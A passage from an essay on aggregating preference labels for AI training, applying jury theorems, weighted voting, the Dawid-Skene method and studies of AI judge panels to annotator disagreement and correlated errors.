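Suppose an annotator is 70% confident that the short answer about rice is correct, but thinks that 65% of colleagues will choose the friendlier long one. An annotator paid a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague would choose the long answer despite believing the short one is correct. If the other annotators reason the same way, they will all choose the long answer, and the developer will see perfect agreement on an option that most of them may believe is wrong. Annotators could earn the full bonus by following any rule they all expect one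 another to follow, such as "pick the longer answer".

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers' own labels can have a similar effect, even if every annotator is honest. Suppose the researchers have a blind spot covering one fifth of comparisons, where they always prefer the worse answer, and are right on the rest. One group of applicants shares the blind spot. They agree with the researchers on 85% of all comparisons but are right on only 71%. Another group is right on 85% of comparisons, both inside and outside the blind spot, so they agree with the researchers on only 71%. A cut-off at 75% agreement, like the soft one used for InstructGPT, would keep the first group and reject the second. The remaining annotators would be less accurate than those rejected and would share the researchers' mistakes. The screening works as intended if annotators are there to apply the researchers'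 judgment to more comparisons, but it is a problem if the labels are supposed to track something else.

It is uncertain how often annotators guess at the expected answer, but their incentive to do so is easy to see. Such guessing differs from the strategic voting that jury theorists usually discuss, in which everyone wants the group to be right. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that even voters with that shared goal may have reason to vote against their own judgment, because a vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and an even split is itself evidence. In an example from *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023), voters nearly always see signs of danger when a virus is dangerous and often see them when it is not. An even split among the others therefore suggests that the virus is harmless, and a strategic voter may vote that way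 despite having seen signs of danger.

The same could happen with the annotators impressed by length, who recognise a correct long answer 80% of the time but a correct short one 60% of the time. Suppose one of five such annotators thinks the long answer is better. If the other four are split two to two, the odds are 9 to 8 that the short answer is correct, even after counting this annotator's own impression. An annotator who cared only about the majority reaching the correct verdict would vote for the short one.

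Annotators probably don't reason like this very often, because they rarely know how many others will judge an item and their pay doesn't usually depend on whether the final label is correct. The theory is also less discouraging than it sounds. Pivato cites a result by Andrew McLennan that if voters all want a correct decision and use the set of strategies most likely to reach it, no single voter can improve the group's chances by switching strategy.

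Economists have designed payments that reward honest reports when nobody can check the answers. Han and colleagues mention two kinds, peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum, and point out that both require people who do not care about the outcome. They are therefore unsuitable for elections but fit paid annotation fairly well. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, annotators give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. In the rice example, if annotators expect 35% of their colleagues to choose the short answer and 45% do, those who chose it receive a bonus despite being in the minority. An annotator who privately favours the short answer then has less reason to hide it.

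These schemes rely on assumptions about what annotators believe about one another, and a group may still settle on some other pattern of answers. They also address only dishonest or lazy reporting. If a confident tone has convinced all five annotators that a false answer is true, all five will still vote for it when paid to be honest.

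## Can competence and independence hold together?

Correlated errors can become independent if we look at one comparison at a time. Suppose five annotators read the same two answers about a medicine, and the answer with the wrong dose has a confident tone. The tone influences all five, but if we already know how strongly it misleads people, we learn nothing more about the fourth annotator from the mistakes of the first three. The other influences differ between annotators. One skipped a paragraph, for example, and another happens to know the drug. Their errors on this pair are therefore roughly independent. But each annotator may also be wrong more often than right on this pair, in which case a majority vote is less accurate than a single annotator's label.

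Dietrich (2008) turned this into a general objection in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, arguing that the conditions that make independence plausible undermine the case for competence, and vice versa.

### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich describes a decision problem by its correct answer and its circumstances, meaning all the common causes of the votes. In preference labelling, the circumstances include the text of both responses, the guidelines and the interface. They don't include causes that affect only one annotator, such as a bad night's sleep.

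A developer can apply Condorcet's theorem to a single decision problem, such as the pair of answers about the medicine. This holds all the common causes fixed, so independence is plausible. Competence may hold too, but the developer can't know whether it does. If 95% of annotators choose the confident answer, their competence on this pair is either about 95% or about 5%. To find out which, the developer has to know whether the text is misleading, and therefore which answer is correct, in which case the vote is unnecessary.

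Alternatively, the developer can apply the theorem to a comparison drawn at random from the whole dataset. Competence is then plausible, because misleading comparisons are probably a minority. Dietrich adds that people who noticed they were usually wrong could become competent by reversing all their judgments, although annotators rarely learn which of their labels were wrong. But independence fails, because the circumstances vary between comparisons, so one annotator's mistake suggests that the text misled others too.

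Dietrich writes of competence and independence that "one cannot have it both ways." The conflict is easy to miss if we think of the whole dataset when defending competence and of a single pair when defending independence.

If annotators had only shared evidence and all interpreted it alike, fixing the circumstances would remove nearly all the variation between them. Competence on each pair would then be close to 0 or 1, and a second annotator would add almost no information. But annotators often disagree about a pair, so private differences must affect their labels, and extra votes can average those differences out.

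### Theorems with weaker premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents two theorems that allow for common causes. Both use a variable x, called the facts, which can cover as many or as few of the common causes as we choose. The Conditional Jury Theorem has two premises:

- **Conditional independence:** once the facts are fixed, whatever they are, annotators are right or wrong independently.
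- **Conditional competence:** whatever the facts are, every annotator has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

The conclusions are the same as Condorcet's. Which assumption is harder to satisfy depends on what x includes. In the most common version, x is just the correct answer. Annotators must then be competent both when the long answer is correct and when the short one is, and common causes still make their errors correlated. Adding those causes to x restores independence, but annotators must then be competent even on pairs where one answer is fluent but false.

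Dietrich and Spiekermann found a way out in 2013 with what the encyclopedia calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. It keeps conditional independence but replaces conditional competence with a weaker premise, tendency to competence. Let p_x be the probability that an annotator is right when the facts are x, again the same for everyone. The facts vary between comparisons, so p_x does too. If it can take only certain separate values, tendency to competence means that, for every ε above zero:

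$$P\left(p_x = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\right) \;\ge\; P\left(p_x = \tfrac12 - \varepsilon\right)$$

For example, comparisons that annotators get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as those they get right 30% of the time. The same must hold for 60% and 40%, and for every other pair that adds up to 100%.

Under these premises, adding two annotators never makes the majority less reliable, because a vote raises accuracy on a 70% comparison by exactly as much as it lowers it on a 30% comparison. If the 70% comparisons are at least as common, the gains at least equal the losses.

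But the majority's reliability no longer approaches certainty, unless annotators are competent whatever the facts. As the panel grows, it approaches a limit:

$$P(\text{majority is right}) \;\to\; P\left(p_x > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\, P\left(p_x = \tfrac12\right)$$

A huge panel is right when the circumstances favour the truth and wrong when they are misleading. When they are neutral, each vote is like a coin toss, so the majority is right half the time. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a voter's chance of being right, p_x, is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. One voter is right 57% of the time and a majority of five 60%, and no panel can do better than 65%.

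### When extra labels stop helping

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four fifths of comparisons, but only 35% of the time on the rest, where a fluent falsehood misleads them. Their errors are independent on any given comparison. The majority is then right this often:

| Annotators | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 35.0% | 71.0% |
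| 3 | 89.6% | 28.2% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 23.5% | 80.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 14.9% | 82.0% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at eleven annotators and then falls back towards 80%, the share of comparisons on which most annotators are right. This can happen because the dataset violates tendency to competence, which would require comparisons with a competence of 65% to be at least as common as those with 35%. The dataset has none at 65%. Up to eleven annotators, the gains on comparisons with a competence of 80% outweigh the losses on those with 35%, but after that the losses are larger.

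Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains the timing. Votes settle a comparison quickly if competence is far from one half and slowly if it is close. Here 80% is further from one half than 35%, so the gains run out before the losses do. For the k-th pair of annotators added to the first one, the formula for adding two voters gives:

$$\frac{\text{gain on ordinary comparisons}}{\text{loss on misleading comparisons}} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.16^k}{0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.2275^k} \approx 8 \times 0.70^k$$

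The gain is 5.6 times the loss for the first added pair, but slightly smaller than the loss for the sixth, which takes the panel from eleven to thirteen.

A dataset can violate tendency to competence without any such decline. If annotators were right 65% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 10% of the time on misleading ones, accuracy would keep rising with panel size, from 54% towards 80%. Satisfying the condition also doesn't mean that the labels are good. If competence on the misleading comparisons in the table were 20% instead of 35%, the dataset would satisfy the condition, because a competence of 80% would be more common than one of 20%. Accuracy would then rise steadily, but it would be lower than the accuracy in the table for every panel size up to 21.

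The decline can also be too slow to matter. In another example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, voters are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, and a huge group only 50%. But a group of 1,001 is still right about 63% of the time, and a group of five does almost exactly as well as a single voter. Labelling panels are small, so developers should worry mainly about text that misleads a clear majority of labellers.

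AI judges allow a clean test because a developer can put the same question to the same model many times, with only random variation between its answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked six models whether AI coding agents had met written requirements. For five of the models, the majority of nine answers scored higher than a single answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the majority of three scored 0.6 points higher than a single answer, but the majority of nine scored 3.6 points lower. This model was usually wrong on about 20% of the requirements, and on those its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five.

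In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found through simulations and mathematical analysis that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate over a realistic mix of easy and hard tasks. A Santa Fe Institute summary puts the best size at around five to seven. The best size depends on the mix. It is eleven in the table and five in the earlier example, where competence was 90% on ordinary comparisons and 30% on misleading ones.

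A developer could look for the peak by collecting several labels on a sample of comparisons with known answers. Liu proves that five labels per comparison are enough to estimate the accuracy of panels of one, three or five interchangeable annotators, but in general not of panels of seven or more, however many comparisons the sample contains. Two datasets can produce the same pattern of votes among five annotators and still differ in how larger panels would perform.

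### Guidelines and calibration sessions

Developers often try to improve labels with written guidelines and calibration sessions, in which annotators label practice items and discuss the ones they got wrong. This can make annotators more accurate, but a flawed guideline can also lead them to make the same mistakes. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends partly on the size of the panel.

Suppose each untrained annotator has a 70% chance of being right on any given comparison. The annotators then follow a guideline to check numbers carefully and to prefer the answer that cites more sources. Their accuracy rises to 90% on nine tenths of comparisons but drops to 20% on the other tenth, where the extra sources are irrelevant.

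| Annotators | Majority is right without the guideline | Majority is right with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The guideline is worth having with the three to five annotators that developers typically use. A panel would need more than nine annotators to do better without it, and probably more than that, because untrained annotators also share mistakes.

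In the Competence-Sensitive theorem, the guideline is one of the facts, so it doesn't threaten conditional independence. It matters only through its effect on competence for each kind of comparison. For a very large panel, a change in competence matters only if it crosses one half. Raising competence from 45% to 55% turns a wrong verdict into a right one, but raising it from 70% to 90% changes nothing. A small panel benefits from both increases.

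Peng and colleagues took unusual care over their human labels. They chose annotation teams that had scored above 90% on a pilot set, trained them further, and revised the guideline to prevent the errors they had seen. The hired annotators and a separate internal group then labelled all 2,458 items independently and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. Comparing the two sets of labels should catch most mistakes made by only one group. But a mistake in the guideline could lead both groups to the same wrong label, leaving no disagreement to review.

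A developer can look for such mistakes by checking some unanimous labels against outside evidence, or by giving a few comparisons to capable people who haven't seen the guideline.

### The same debate about juries

Political theorists have had a similar debate about whether jurors and citizens should discuss a question before voting. Rawls and others doubted that voters who influence one another are independent, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a voter who is persuaded by another's argument isn't simply copying that person's vote. Dietrich thinks both sides can be right, because discussion correlates votes across different problems, but the votes can still be independent once we hold the problem fixed, including what was said in the discussion.

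The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually makes individuals more competent, because each person can draw on more sources, but also makes the group's members more alike. Some experiments support this. *Due deference to denialism*, a paper about why people reject scientific findings, cites research on a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, and 70% do after group discussion. If five people each had a 10% chance of solving it and voted without discussion between the right answer and one tempting wrong one, the majority would be right less than 1% of the time.

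But the puzzle has a solution that one person can demonstrate to the others. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, studies of group problem-solving suggest that a single member can correct a mistaken majority when the answer can be demonstrated, and that strong arguments matter more than confidence. An annotator who finds the right dose in a medical reference could probably convince four colleagues. It is much harder to demonstrate that well-off people must give up their holidays for charity, so discussing that question may just spread the most persuasive person's view.

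When no one demonstrates the correct answer, social influence can strengthen whichever side is already ahead. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) examined groups whose members revised their numerical estimates under one another's influence, and converted those estimates into votes on whether a number was above or below a threshold. The majority tended to grow whether or not it was right.

Discussion may also affect how hard people work. Guha (2017), in *Should Jurors Deliberate?*, modeled jurors who choose how much effort to make and found that discussion improves verdicts only above a certain jury size, provided effort is not too burdensome. Panels of three to five annotators might fall below such a threshold, though the model wasn't designed for them.

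A sensible compromise is to have annotators label separately, then discuss the comparisons they disagree about and look up the facts. The developer should keep the original labels, because votes cast after a discussion are not independent, and five that match may reflect one good argument or one confident speaker.

### What extra annotators can buy

Extra annotators can correct private errors, such as a slip of the mouse, a missed sentence or a gap in one person's knowledge. In the example with fluent falsehoods, going from one annotator to five raises accuracy by nine percentage points, and going from five to eleven adds only two more. But no number of extra annotators can make the majority reliable on the misleading comparisons.

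New evidence can raise competence on comparisons that annotators usually get wrong. If a fact-checking tool raised competence on these comparisons from 35% to 60%, a majority vote of five annotators with the tool would be right on 89% of all comparisons, compared with 82% for eleven annotators without it. With larger panels, accuracy would approach 100%. If the tool raised competence only to 50%, accuracy would approach 90% as the panel grew.

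The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between adding information and adding interpretations of the same information. Doctors who each run a separate test on a patient add information, whereas annotators who read the same two answers mostly add interpretations. Even perfect readers can't tell which dose is right if the text contains no clue. Letting annotators search for themselves adds information unless they all end up on the same mistaken website, just as something unusual about the patient could spoil every test.

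Different expertise can also help, but an ordinary majority vote may lose much of the benefit. Suppose two annotators are each right 35% of the time on misleading comparisons, and a pharmacist who joins them is right 90% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right only 53% of the time, because the two annotators can outvote the pharmacist.

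## Can weighting annotators or adding AI judges improve on a simple majority?

A simple majority counts every vote equally, so it wastes some of the pharmacist's knowledge. A developer who knew each annotator's competence could give the pharmacist's vote more weight, and if the votes are independent, an exact formula determines how much more.

### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct before the vote. As with equally competent annotators, a vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A and a vote for B divides them, but each annotator i now has a separate ratio, p_i/(1 − p_i). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

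$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ is correct})}{P(B \text{ is correct})} = \sum_{\text{votes for } A} w_i - \sum_{\text{votes for } B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The best rule adds up the weights on each side and picks the option with the larger total. No other rule makes fewer errors, because this one always picks the option more likely to be correct. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman also cite a 1979 proof by Shapley.

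An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while three who are right 60% of the time have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. If the strong annotator chooses A and the other three choose B, A still has a 73% chance of being correct. Overruling the strong annotator would take six of the weaker ones. In this panel of four, the best rule therefore always follows the strong annotator and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority that settles ties by a coin toss is right only 76% of the time.

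Weaker annotators can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one strong member alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three decide when they don't.

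An annotator who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. The pharmacist's two colleagues are right 35% of the time on misleading comparisons, so their weights there would be −0.62. But they may be right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons, where their weights should be positive. To switch between the two weights, the developer would have to know which comparisons are misleading.

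Even a stable weight is hard to measure. If an annotator gets nine out of ten test items right, the 95% confidence interval for their competence runs from about 60% to 98%, which corresponds to weights from 0.4 to 4.0.

### When a simple majority is already the best rule

With three annotators who are all better than chance, weighting changes the label only if one person's weight exceeds the other two's combined. If two annotators are right 70% of the time, the third has to be right more than 84.5% of the time to overrule them. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the most accurate one. If the weakest improves to 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows exactly when simple majority is best, and when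 it is better to take a simple majority among only the most competent members.

For equally competent annotators, the remaining question is whether one option is more likely to be correct from the start. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, compared a simple majority with the best possible rule, which uses the annotators' true error rates and the true frequency of each answer. Let e be each annotator's error rate, and s the share of items on which a particular option is correct. If e is below one half and the same for both options, a simple majority gives the same label as the best rule on every item exactly when

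$$e < s < 1-e$$

In other words, each annotator has to be more accurate than someone who always guesses the more common answer. When both options are correct equally often, any accuracy above one half is enough. If a stronger model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs, annotators have to be right more than 80% of the time, so 85% is enough and 60% is not. When annotators are better at recognizing one option than the other, the permitted range for s shifts by an amount that depends on the size of the panel. Suppose three annotators are each right 90% of the time when the first option is correct and 60% of the time when the second is. A simple majority is then the best rule if the first option is correct on between 54% and 94% of items, but not if both are correct equally often.

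Purificato and colleagues also tested the result on public datasets with answer keys. On one set of 500 items, with 20 labels each and nearly balanced classes, a simple majority and the rule that used error rates estimated from the key were both right 94.2% of the time. On another set, where one class made up 78% of items, the majority was right 74.0% of the time and the rule using error rates 78.4%.

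Majority vote is optimal here only in the sense that no other rule is right more often given the same votes. If five annotators are each right 51% of the time, a simple majority is the best rule, but it is right only about 52% of the time. The result also assumes that annotators err independently once the correct answer is fixed.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers seldom have an answer key large enough to measure every annotator. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the same problem in medical records, where several observers may record a patient's response differently and nobody knows the true one. Their method starts with a rough guess, often the majority's verdicts, and then alternates between two steps:

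1. Take the current estimates of the annotators' reliability as given, and calculate how likely each option is to be correct on each item.
2. Take those probabilities as given, and re-estimate each annotator's reliability as the expected share of their labels that are right.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. EM, short for expectation-maximization, is a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for every kind of mistake, such as calling a short answer better when the long one is correct, but a single reliability per annotator is enough to show how it works.

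Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 44, Ana alone disagrees with the others on 12, Ben on 14 and Carla on 30. If the majority is always right, Ana is right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Carla 70%. The first step uses these figures to calculate how likely the majority is to be right after each kind of split:

| Split | Comparisons | Majority is right (first round) | Majority is right (final) |
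|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana alone disagrees | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| Ben alone disagrees | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Carla alone disagrees | 30 | 95% | 96% |

The second step uses the first-round probabilities to re-estimate each annotator's reliability. Ana sided with the majority in three of the four voting patterns, and when she disagreed alone, she had a 34% probability of being right. Her expected number of right labels is 44 × 0.99 + 14 × 0.74 + 30 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.34, or about 86.5 out of 100. Estimated reliability falls to 84% for Ben and 63% for Carla.

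Further rounds move the estimates towards 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", and Ana's estimate is still below 87% after five rounds. With the final figures, Ana's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the method reverses the majority's verdict on the 12 comparisons where she alone disagreed. If the model's assumptions hold, this raises accuracy from 87.6% to 90%.

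The method can separate Ana from Carla because accurate annotators agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. But reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same pattern of agreement. The method arrives at the higher figures because it starts from the majority's verdicts, which is justified only if annotators are better than chance on the whole. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains the other main assumption, that annotators' responses are independent given the correct label.

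On real data, the results vary widely. In Purificato and colleagues' tests, Dawid and Skene's method scored 94.0% on one dataset, where a simple majority scored 90.5%. On another, with about 5,000 items and five labels per item, it scored 50.2% and the majority scored 88.7%. A score so close to chance on balanced classes suggests that the fitting procedure failed, but a developer without an answer key might not notice.

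### How a shared mistake becomes the estimated truth

Suppose 20% of the comparisons in a dataset are misleading, and five annotators are each right 90% of the time on the rest. On the misleading comparisons, four of them always choose a confident falsehood, while the fifth checks the facts and is still right 90% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the four are each right 72% of the time and the fact-checker is right 90% of the time.

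If Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority's verdicts, it gets this backwards. The four agree with the majority 92% of the time and the fact-checker only 74%, so the method gives each of the four more than twice the fact-checker's weight. When the fact-checker disagrees with all of them, the method puts the probability that the four are right above 99.9%. Further rounds don't help, because the four's agreement with one another keeps their estimated reliability high.

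An answer key would correct the reliability estimates but not the labels on the misleading comparisons. Based on their true competences, the four have weights of 0.94 each and the fact-checker has 2.20. The four still outvote the fact-checker, 3.78 to 2.20, because the formula counts their shared habit as four separate pieces of evidence.

Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are correlated into blocs, finding each bloc's verdict, and weighting the blocs as if they were individual voters. If the four annotators form one bloc, its verdict is right about 78% of the time, less often than the fact-checker's. The best rule is then to follow the fact-checker on every comparison, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. However, the bloc is hard to identify from the votes alone. The four agree unusually often on some comparisons,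 but four careful annotators and one careless one could produce the same pattern, so a developer would need some outside evidence about who is right.

Taking the difficulty of each comparison into account does not solve this problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability that annotator m is right about item i is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

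Here α_m is the annotator's ability, and β_i is higher for easier items. A negative β_i describes a misleading item, which able annotators are more likely than not to get wrong. But reversing both the sign of β_i and the correct answer leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether a comparison is easy and most able annotators got it right, or misleading and most of them got it wrong.

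Sometimes no set of weights gives the best rule. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right 90% of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong. A simple majority is right 81% of the time, while a rule that follows two-to-one majorities but chooses the opposite of a unanimous vote is right 82% of the time. Real panels are unlikely to behave like this, but *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves more generally that majority voting can do worse than the best rule when hidden factors affect several AI judges at once.

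### Inferring a collective preference

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, applied the idea of a hidden true label to the training of language models. They assume that behind each recorded label there is a collective preference, which the annotator reports correctly with some probability η. The language model in training supplies its own estimate, q, of the probability that the recorded winner is the collectively preferred response. The probability that the label is correct is then

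$$c = \frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta+(1-q)(1-\eta)}$$

One step calculates c for each label. The other trains the language model with weight c on the recorded preference and 1 − c on the opposite one. It also moves each annotator's η towards the average c of their labels. Unlike Dawid and Skene's original method, this doesn't need several people to judge the same pair, because it uses the language model's estimate in place of a second vote.

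If η is 0.9 and the language model has no view about a pair (q = 0.5), the label counts as 90% likely to be correct (c = 90%). If q is 0.1, c falls to 50% and the label has no effect on the direction of training. If q is 0.02, c is about 16%, and training pushes mostly towards the response the annotator rejected.

Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four existing training methods and tested it on two language models. It improved the results in every combination, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers. The largest gain depended on the starting value of η. One model's score rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only to about 31% with three other starting values.

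These experiments did not test whether the method can tell good annotators from bad ones. The main datasets did not identify the annotators, so the team treated all labels as coming from one annotator. A separate experiment did recover different levels of reliability, but it used GPT-4o's labels as the truth and created the differences by adding artificial errors. The team's proof that the estimates converge on the true reliability requires a perfectly calibrated language model. If most labels favour answers with a confident tone, the language model will learn to favour them too, and an annotator who notices an error in a confident answer will then be rated as less reliable.

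The method also treats disagreement that comes from different values as noise, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) similarly points out that Dawid and Skene's method assumes one true class per item, which conflicts with any attempt to preserve real differences of opinion.

### Nine AI judges and about two effective votes

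AI judges are cheap, so a developer could enlarge a panel by adding models instead of people. Whether this helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 items from each of the three language tasks used in the human comparison. Kohli then repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with known correct choices.

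To predict how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli estimated each judge's error rates at three levels of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about the items. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently using those error rates. The real panels did much worse:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
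| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing between hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing between responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three language tasks, the panels fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. The best single judge matched or beat the panel almost everywhere, though Kohli needed the answer key to identify it. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

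Weighting barely helped. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. On MNLI, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

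This is partly because the judges were about equally accurate. Their error rates on MNLI ranged from 28% to 36%, so the best judge's optimal weight was only about 1.6 times the worst judge's, and a weighted vote would usually agree with the majority. The larger problem, as in the fact-checker example, is that weights based on accuracy can't remove a mistake that most of the panel shares.

Choosing more varied judges didn't help much either. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, and a panel with only the best model from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The last four judges added only 0.22 effective votes to the first five.

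Ten human labels on the three language tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This seems to favour human annotators over AI judges, though the human figure may be too high because Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from the pooled responses of 100 annotators, whose majority also served as the answer key.

The answer key may also make the AI judges' mistakes look more similar than they were. If most people misread an item, AI judges who all read it correctly were counted as sharing an error. RewardBench avoids this problem, and the AI panel was still worth only about two votes there. The low figure for AI judges is therefore better supported than the claim that people are twice as independent.

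### More accurate judges, more similar mistakes

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested AI judges on preference data. They gave five small open models two styles of prompt each, which made ten judges worth 3.5 effective votes together. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a subset of RewardBench 2, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 effective votes. Those accuracy figures may be unreliable, since Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because AI models had supplied some of its reference labels.

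A simple majority of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more than their average. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, it was right 68.0% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%. Voting can reduce accuracy when the judges tend to be wrong together on some pairs and right separately on others.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more varied but did not always make the majority verdict more accurate. A panel of six strong judges and five small ones had 3.8 effective votes on RewardBench, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel's majority was right 71.3% of the time, more often than the three strong judges.

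Hossain and colleagues also looked for better ways to decide which majority verdicts to keep as training data. One of their methods gives a verdict less weight if the judges supporting it tend to make the same mistakes, and another counts only supporters outside a group known to be vulnerable to a particular error. Because each works better for a different pattern of shared errors, they used a small set of trusted labels to choose between a simple majority, a three-quarters threshold and these methods. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, with 100 trusted labels each, this procedure selected the simple majority every time.

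A developer could also add an AI judge to a human panel. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time and three people are each right 75% of the time, all independently. With equal votes and a coin toss for ties, the four are right 90% of the time, which is worse than the judge alone. With optimal weights, the judge decides unless all three people disagree with it, in which case it is more likely to be wrong than right. This gives 95.6% accuracy, slightly better than the judge alone. The improvement disappears if the people consult the same AI system before voting.

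### Too little disagreement and the option to abstain

How often AI advisers disagree can reveal whether they make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often independent advisers should split with at least two on each side. If each adviser is right more than 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than such a split, however large the panel. At 70% accuracy, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel reaches 14 advisers, and at 60% once it reaches six. If a real panel splits much less often than its members' accuracy implies, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, the advisers are probably not independent.

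Letting unreliable judges abstain can also improve a vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents that learn their own competence from feedback. Each agent answers practice questions and learns which answers were right. It then votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its competence is above one half. If the agents' average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, and the confidence threshold does not exclude too many competent agents, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

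Karge simulated groups in which half the agents were right 35% of the time and the other half 75%. Each agent answered 19 practice questions. At the lower of the thresholds Karge discusses, an agent with no prior view votes if it got at least ten right. About 99% of the better agents pass, but only 9% of the weaker ones do, so the average competence of those who vote rises from 55% to about 72%. In the simulations, groups with this filter were right more often than groups in which everyone voted, but a very strict threshold excluded too many of the better agents and made the results worse.

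Like a fixed weight, the filter doesn't help with a comparison that misleads nearly everyone. It removes agents who are usually wrong, but agents with good records still vote. The theorem also assumes that agents err independently, and Karge has not yet tested it on real language models. Human annotators would need practice questions with reliable answers and would have to learn which of their labels were wrong, which they rarely do. Asking them how sure they feel is a poor substitute, because people are sometimes more confident when they have accepted a falsehood.

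## What justifies majority vote if annotators are expressing taste?

Better weights on annotators' votes help only when the annotators are looking for the same correct answer. If they are choosing between an excited and a neutral answer about a birthday party based on the tone they enjoy, they aren't making errors that a vote could correct. A defence of the majority's choice then has to rest on how the vote treats people. Political theorists call this a procedural defence.

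### May's theorem

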